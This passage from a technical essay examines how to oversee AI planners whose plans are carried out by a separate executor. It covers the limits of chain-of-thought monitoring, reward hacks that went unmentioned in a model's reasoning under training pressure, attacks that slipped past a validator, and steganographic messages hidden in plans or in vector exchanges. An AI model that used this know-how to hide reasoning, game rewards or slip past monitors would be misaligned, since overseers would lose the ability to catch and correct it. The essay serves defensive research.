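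If breaking a rule earns an extra reward of 1 and the penalty is 20, an agent gains on average by breaking any rule that the monitor enforces less than 5% of the time. Further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers the chance that a violation is caught. Baum argues that such training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. A better monitor helps, but if the AI could cause major harm, even one failure of the monitor is unacceptable.

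By this argument, if a planner's training rewarded approval, a good record of approved plans is weak evidence that the planner can be trusted. The argument is based on incentives, not measurements, and it doesn't show that every planner trained this way will cheat.

### What monitors learn from written reasoning

Researchers have few measurements of how well people or models can judge plans from an untrusted planner. They know more about reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of whether a monitor, itself a language model, can work out what another model is doing. The tests are of three kinds:

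- **Interventions.** Researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that this is why its behaviour changed.
- **Processes.** The model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one it used.
- **Outcomes.** The researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

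In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, although OpenAI warns that much larger ones might. The monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, GPT-4o effectively monitored the stronger o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks.

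Monitors also raise false alarms. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested six models and found that monitors often flagged harmless reasoning as a problem. An overseer who gets frequent false alarms may start to ignore them.

OpenAI suggests two reasons why the reasoning is so informative. Training doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the model has no incentive to hide anything. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the text tends to contain the thoughts that matter to the answer.

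### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

The first reason no longer holds if developers train on the reasoning itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of one such training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They concern reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended:

| Measure | Change during training |
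|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the first and third rows count the same kind of hack, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

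*CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor's verdict on an agent's reasoning to the reward can make the agent more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimization is light. Developers have no reliable way to tell in advance how much optimization is too much.

Models might also hide their reasoning deliberately. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, researchers instructed 13 models to reason in particular ways, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. No model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and some noticed they were failing but still couldn't comply. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. But language models may not always have so little control. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current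 model, and that nobody had known this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

### Which lessons apply to plans

Reading a model's chain of thought has an advantage over watching its actions, but that advantage doesn't transfer directly to plans, because a model writes its chain of thought mainly for its own use and a plan for somebody else. In one OpenAI experiment, researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The reasoning the model wrote before replying to these questions gave monitors more information than the reply alone. A plan is more like the reply, so an overseer should expect it to reveal less than the reasoning behind it.

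The finding that models struggle to control their reasoning is no reason to trust a plan either, because a plan is ordinary output and developers train models to follow instructions about output. A planner that can write a plan in lowercase on request can also leave out incriminating words such as "accomplice".

Training pressure is a bigger problem for plans than for chains of thought. Developers can choose not to reward or punish a chain of thought, and OpenAI has committed not to do so with the reasoning of its frontier models. They can't exempt a plan in the same way, because the plan determines whether the task succeeds, and rewarding success therefore rewards writing certain plans. If reviewers' rejections also feed into training, the planner learns what reviewers object to.

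Separating the planner from the executor can stop the planner from hiding a step by leaving it out of the plan. The model in Google's run could stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, because the same model wrote the reasoning and the solution. If the executor is an ordinary program, a step that the planner leaves out doesn't happen. Penalizing payments to unknown accounts can then teach the planner to disguise them, perhaps as payments to "Northgate Papers", but not to make them without listing them. Disguised payments are hard to spot, but they are still in the plan for the reviewer to examine. If the executor is a capable model, omission becomes possible again, because the planner can leave the choice of account open.

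Separation also doesn't depend on the planner thinking in words. Korbak and colleagues point out that some models reason in their activations instead of in text, which limits what an overseer can see even if nothing in training encourages hiding. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. If such a model were the planner, it could still influence a separated executor only through the plan, but the reviewer would know less about why it wrote that plan.

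A sensible design would therefore keep both the planner's private reasoning and its plan. A monitor reads the reasoning, which training does not reward or penalize, and the executor receives only the plan. If the plan includes a payment for a delivery of paper but the reasoning mentions an accomplice, the monitor can stop the payment. Neither text has to be trustworthy by itself, but the monitor would miss a planner that reasons without writing its intentions down and then produces a plausible plan.

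Reviewers could also grade plans for readability before relying on them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score reasoning for legibility and for coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Coverage would be a demanding standard for a plan, since "pay account 5521" would fail unless the planner also explained how it chose the account. But that explanation could be false, and Emmons and colleagues say their scores are no substitute for tests against models that are trying to evade a monitor.

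### Putting a validator between planner and executor

In Fokou's Parallax, the planner proposes one action at a time, and a validator judges the action without relying on the planner's reasons or seeing the conversation that led to it. Fokou argues that this works whatever the cause of a bad proposal. The validator treats a request to delete the user's files the same way whether it comes from an injected instruction, a misaligned planner or an honest mistake.

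The validator has four levels, and most actions need only the first one or two:

1. Fixed rules allow or refuse an action according to its type and target, or send it to a later level.
2. A set of 37 hand-written patterns and a small trained classifier look for signs of an attack. Either can block the action.
3. A separate language model judges unclear cases. It sees only the proposed action, and by default it can make 100 judgments a day.
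4. A person decides what remains. If nobody answers within five minutes, the validator refuses the action.

An error at any level also leads to a refusal. The executor has no reasoning model of its own, so it can't reinterpret an action that the validator has approved.

To simulate a worst-case planner, Fokou's test program bypassed the planner and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the validator. In its default setting, the validator blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and allowed all 50 legitimate actions. The three attacks it missed all looked fairly innocent out of context. One deleted a temporary file, and another sent data to a plausible web address. In a stricter setting, the validator blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those false alarms because it was trained on injected text, not agents' actions.

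These are good results for a boundary that assumes nothing about the planner, but the test was easier than real use would be. Early runs exposed gaps in the rules, and Fokou closed them and added 17 patterns before the reported run. The 98.9% is therefore partly a score on attacks that had been used to improve the defence, and new attacks would probably succeed more often. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a validator that wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate actions would still have about an 8% chance of allowing all 50 in the test.

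The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no attacker learned from a refusal and tried again, as an untrusted planner could in Baum's analysis. Only four of the 12 cases meant for human approval reached that level, and there a script supplied the right answer in place of a person, so the test doesn't show what a tired bookkeeper would do. Fokou also excludes attempts to talk the user into doing something harmful, which is the danger Yudkowsky had in mind.

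The validator might also miss the thefts described earlier. "Pay £1,840 to account 5521" looks like an ordinary payment unless the validator can identify the account's owner. The language model at the third level is given no information about the task, which protects it from manipulation but makes it worse at judging ambiguous actions. Parallax labels sensitive data, so it can catch a planner that reads a password file and later tries to send the contents elsewhere. The labels may not help when a planner merges two supplier records and then pays an invoice, because those steps needn't involve sensitive data. Fokou proposes training a future validator to look for harmful sequences of actions.

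Another weakness is that the validator doesn't analyse what a script will do. If the planner writes a script to a file and then asks to run it, the validator checks only the request to save the file and the command that runs it. A plan written as a program, like the one for the invoice, would need a separate check of every call.

When the validator makes a mistake, Parallax can restore a deleted or overwritten file from a copy it saved beforehand. It can't recall a bank transfer, so Fokou recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions outside the system. The firm could also supply some of the missing context as a fixed rule, such as refusing any payment to an account added in the last 30 days. That rule would stop Friday's payment to account 5521 without anyone having to work out what the planner intended.

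## Can a readable plan carry hidden messages?

The bookkeeper might read a plan as an ordinary payment to Northgate while the executor reads it as a signal to pay account 5521. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) published an early study of this problem in chains of thought, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to work out a user's politics from indirect clues and to hide an intermediate result in an innocent-looking passage. Its answers then matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. They argued that training could unintentionally produce such codes by rewarding correct answers while penalizing some of the reasoning behind them.

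Roger and Greenblatt also tested a defence called paraphrasing, in which a model rewords a text while keeping its meaning. They wrote the best programs they could for hiding information in text, then had a weaker model paraphrase the results. On average, fewer than 3 bits of hidden information survived in each kilobyte of text, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

### Three kinds of hidden text

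Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate three abilities that earlier work often ran together.

- **Steganographic messaging** means hiding already known information in text that looks ordinary. A planner that has chosen account 5521 might conceal the number in a normal-looking plan.
- **Encoded reasoning** means reasoning in a form that people can't read, without disguising it. A reviewer who receives a page of gibberish won't understand it, but can reject it.
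- **Steganographic reasoning** means carrying out a hidden computation inside text that appears to be about something else. A model might seem to compare paper prices while it works out which account the auditors never check.

Steganographic reasoning is the main worry in chain-of-thought monitoring, where long reasoning has to be written down. A separate planner doesn't need it, because it can reason in private and choose the account before it writes the plan. It only has to pass on the result, so the ability to send hidden messages matters most for this design.

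A hidden message in a plan works only if the executor can decode it. An ordinary program just carries out the plan's operations, so it can't act on a second meaning. A language model might, especially if it is a copy of the planner.

### How much could a plan hide?

If the executor acts only on the plan, then the planner's hidden state H affects the action A only through the plan P. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then sets a limit:

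**I(H; A) ≤ I(H; P) ≤ S(P)**

I(H; A) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the hidden state, and I(H; P) is the number that the plan reveals. S(P) is the entropy of the plan, the average number of bits needed to specify which plan the planner wrote. No coding scheme can get around this limit. It also applies when the executor reads an invoice as it works, as long as the planner can't alter the invoice.

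Suppose a plan has exactly five steps, each naming one of 20 tools and nothing else. There are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible plans, so a plan carries at most log₂(3,200,000) ≈ 21.6 bits. A four-digit account number takes 13.3 bits and would fit. If the executor has two accounts to choose from, a single bit is enough to redirect a payment.

Most of those 3.2 million plans would make no sense, and the bookkeeper would reject them. If only eight would get the invoice paid without looking odd, the planner's choice among them carries three bits. The planner could still send the account number by spreading it over five such tasks, if the executor remembered the earlier ones.

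Free wording adds far more room for hidden messages. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers that Llama 2 wrote to a varied set of requests. The answers averaged 783 bits in about 1,270 characters, or 36 times the limit for the five-step plan.

### What models have learned to hide

Schulz and colleagues asked models to answer an ordinary request while hiding a series of numbers in the answer. The prompt supplied the numbers in the messaging tests, while in the steganographic reasoning tests the model had to compute each number from the one before, for instance by tracking a ball as it moved among five cups. Another model scored how suspicious each answer looked. The researchers switched off the models' private reasoning, so the models had to do any long computation in the visible text.

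When given instructions and two worked examples, several frontier models could hide supplied numbers accurately without looking suspicious. Essentially none could do this with numbers they had to compute. They got the first few right and then did no better than chance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to send hidden messages in about a hundred training steps, but after 760 steps of training on hidden reasoning it encoded only 69% of the values correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

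Fine-tuning on correct examples worked better. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: hidden reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
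| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as much fine-tuning as messaging in the six cases where a model learned it, and in five others no model learned it. Two of those five runs stopped early, after about twice as much fine-tuning as messaging took. Encoded reasoning without any disguise never took more than 200 steps to learn. Models can evidently learn to hide information and to reason in encoded form, but struggle to do both at once. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this requires too much of a single pass through the network, which must decode the last value, compute the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer.

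The exception was a task in which the model had to pack items into a bag with a weight limit by trying several combinations and keeping the best. The choice of which combinations to try is largely arbitrary, so the model can use it for hidden reasoning without spoiling the answer. GPT-5.5 learned to do this from examples alone and got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it had to answer at once. The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to do this in about 20 steps. A much larger Qwen model learned it even when the reward depended only on the final hidden answer, although the prompt still described the code.

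Schulz and colleagues didn't test plans, but they point out that agents' transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables. A plan probably resembles the packing task when it contains many choices that no reviewer would question. The short invoice program has few such choices, while the programs that CaMeL-NOVA wrote for operating a computer have many more, because the order of their fallbacks often makes little difference. A plan with that many choices has plenty of room for a hidden message, and possibly for hidden reasoning.

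*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) also found a large gap between the two abilities. Karpov tested 18 combinations of model and task, using problems that the model could usually solve by reasoning openly but not by answering at once. When models had to hide their reasoning in an answer to an unrelated question, they succeeded on at most 11% of the problems in any combination, and on none in most combinations. Writing a row of meaningless dots before answering helped them more than hiding their reasoning did.

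Hiding a known sequence was much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 hid four-digit sequences without an error 54% of the time and eight separate single digits every time, and a monitor did not notice. No model hid 16 or more digits correctly, but an account number is shorter than that. Accuracy rose from one version of Claude Opus to the next.

In both experiments the researchers told or trained the models to hide things, so the results show how well the models can do this, not how inclined they are to do it. Schulz and colleagues also applied their strongest training methods only to models below the frontier, so a frontier model with the same training might do better.

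### What rewording leaves behind

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, distinguish signals in a text's formatting, wording and meaning. They tested paraphrasers on all three, using a task that resembles the split between a planner and an executor. One model call summarizes a loan application, and a second accepts or rejects the applicant after reading only the summary. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary was not supposed to reveal. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had found that ordinary reinforcement learning could teach a model to hide the nationality in the summary. Anwar and colleagues instead trained the model directly on six signals, two of each kind, and measured how often the second call still decided correctly after a paraphraser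 reworded the summary, compared with about 50% for guessing.

| Location of the signal | Original summary | Light rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The light paraphraser damaged the content of 3% of the summaries, but it fully removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one did much better against signals in formatting and wording, but it damaged 16% of the summaries. It replaced exact amounts with vague ones and once changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742. In a payment plan, that kind of mistake could do more harm than the hidden message. A designer could make the paraphraser copy every number and name exactly, but the planner could then use them to carry a signal.

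Neither paraphraser did much to remove messages carried by a plan's meaning, and a paraphraser that preserves meaning can't be expected to. The choice of steps is part of that meaning, so "Pay the invoice, then file it" might become "Settle the bill and store a copy", with the same two steps in the same order. Roger and Greenblatt had foreseen that a paraphraser weak enough to trust may not know whether it can safely swap two function calls, or may be unable to replace a major choice with an equally good one. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that some signals survive ordinary rewording well, but that a paraphraser told what to remove can eliminate much of them.

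Rewording also takes time and can lower quality. Roger and Greenblatt estimated in 2023 that having GPT-3.5 reword GPT-4's output would add only 5% to the price but 50% to the delay. Rewording lowered scores by 8% on general requests and hardly at all on mathematics.

### Other ways to close the channel

| Defence | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | Many signals in formatting and wording | The choice and order of steps | Delay and altered facts |
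| Fixed plan format | Free wording, comments and layout | The choice of steps and values | Some plans become hard to express |
| Length limit | Room for long messages | Short messages | Details the executor needs |
| Different or weaker executor | Codes that rely on shared habits | Codes the executor can work out | Possibly worse execution |
| Fresh executor for each task | Codes and messages built up over several tasks | Messages within one plan | No learning from earlier tasks |

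A fixed format can remove more than a paraphraser can because a program can enforce it without interpreting prose. The program can delete comments, rename variables in a standard way and sort steps whose order doesn't matter. If the order of all five steps in the earlier example is irrelevant, sorting them leaves 42,504 distinct plans and lowers the limit from 21.6 to 15.4 bits. But sorting requires knowing which steps are independent. A rigid format can also have drawbacks, as it did for the list-based version of Baya.

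Length limits alone are a weak defense against hidden messages. At the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured for Llama 2, a 300-character text has about 180 bits of entropy, many times the amount needed to encode an account number. Yet Liu's agents already lost useful information at this length.

The evidence for using a different executor is better. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages, along with the rule the writer had used. Gemini 3.5 Flash had written nearly all of the texts. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Viteri and colleagues' test with GPT-2 relied on a similar idea.

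Much of this protection disappears if the executor learns what to look for. On another set of 72 texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered five messages at first and 57 after Tailor and colleagues explained how to extract them. The planner should therefore have no influence over the executor's standing instructions. Using a weaker executor may not reduce performance much if the plan is detailed, since CaMeL-NOVA gained little from using a stronger model to read the screen. The reduction will be larger if the plan leaves decisions to the executor.

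An executor started fresh for each plan has no memory of earlier ones, so the planner can't spread a message across them. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of agents can develop a private understanding through repeated interaction, but a receiver without the shared history usually does little better than chance. A fresh start doesn't remove habits that two copies of a model share through their weights, so it works best when the executor is also a different model from the planner.

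### Comparing the executor with a trusted reader

An overseer can also look for hidden messages by their effects. Anwar and colleagues compare how much a text helps its intended receiver with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code. Let u be a model's score on some test, with subscript E for the executor and T for the trusted reader. The steganographic gap is

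**Δ = [u_E(with plan) − u_E(without)] − [u_T(with plan) − u_T(without)]**

Suppose the test is to predict which of two accounts the planner has privately chosen. If reading the plan raises the executor's accuracy from 50% to 90% but the trusted reader's only to 60%, the gap of 30 percentage points means the executor is getting information from the plan that the trusted reader can't find.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to reason in a code about a series of coin flips. A reader that didn't know the code missed 92% of the benefit that the trained model got from the text, but this gap was close to zero when the reader was the same trained model. They then trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap without changing the trained model's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable, which is more useful to an overseer than deleting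 it.

The test can miss hidden messages. To choose the test, an overseer has to guess what the message is about, and they also need to know the right answers. An executor that realizes it is being tested could deliberately do badly, and a test run today won't detect a message that takes effect next month. A gap can also appear without a hidden message if the trusted reader is less capable, so Anwar and colleagues recommend using several readers.

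### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

All these methods assume that the planner sends text. Agents can also pass each other internal vectors, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes. For example, one agent can hand over its key-value cache, which stores what the model's attention mechanism needs from earlier tokens. If both agents run on the same model, the second can continue as if it had done the first one's reasoning itself. *KVMARK*, a 2026 paper on protecting such caches from tampering, presents removing the text bottleneck as an advantage.

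*Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) reports that sharing caches let the receiving model start its reply up to 12.2 times sooner than exchanging text did. The method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) was also more accurate than text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair when the receiver lacked the sender's context. However, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which vectors matched text but never beat it, and notes that deployed agents still communicate in text. Exchanging vectors also requires access to the internals of both models, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out, and this rules out many commercial models.

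Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how safety changes when models communicate through vectors instead of text. They connected models with small trained links that translate one model's vectors into input for the next. Compared with text, the links reduced the number of tokens by 30% to 53% and improved accuracy in five of six comparisons. But in a two-agent system, the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 4.4 to 31.1 out of 100. The researchers had trained the links only on harmless data and had not changed either model, but the receiving model became much less likely to begin its answer with a refusal.

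The larger problem for an overseer is that the message is no longer in words, so a bookkeeper who opened it would find only numbers. A single vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,000 times the limit for the five-step plan. Researchers can still test whether such a message matters by swapping it for one from a different question, as in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026). The independence condition can also hold even though the message is unreadable, since the executor may still receive nothing else from the planner.
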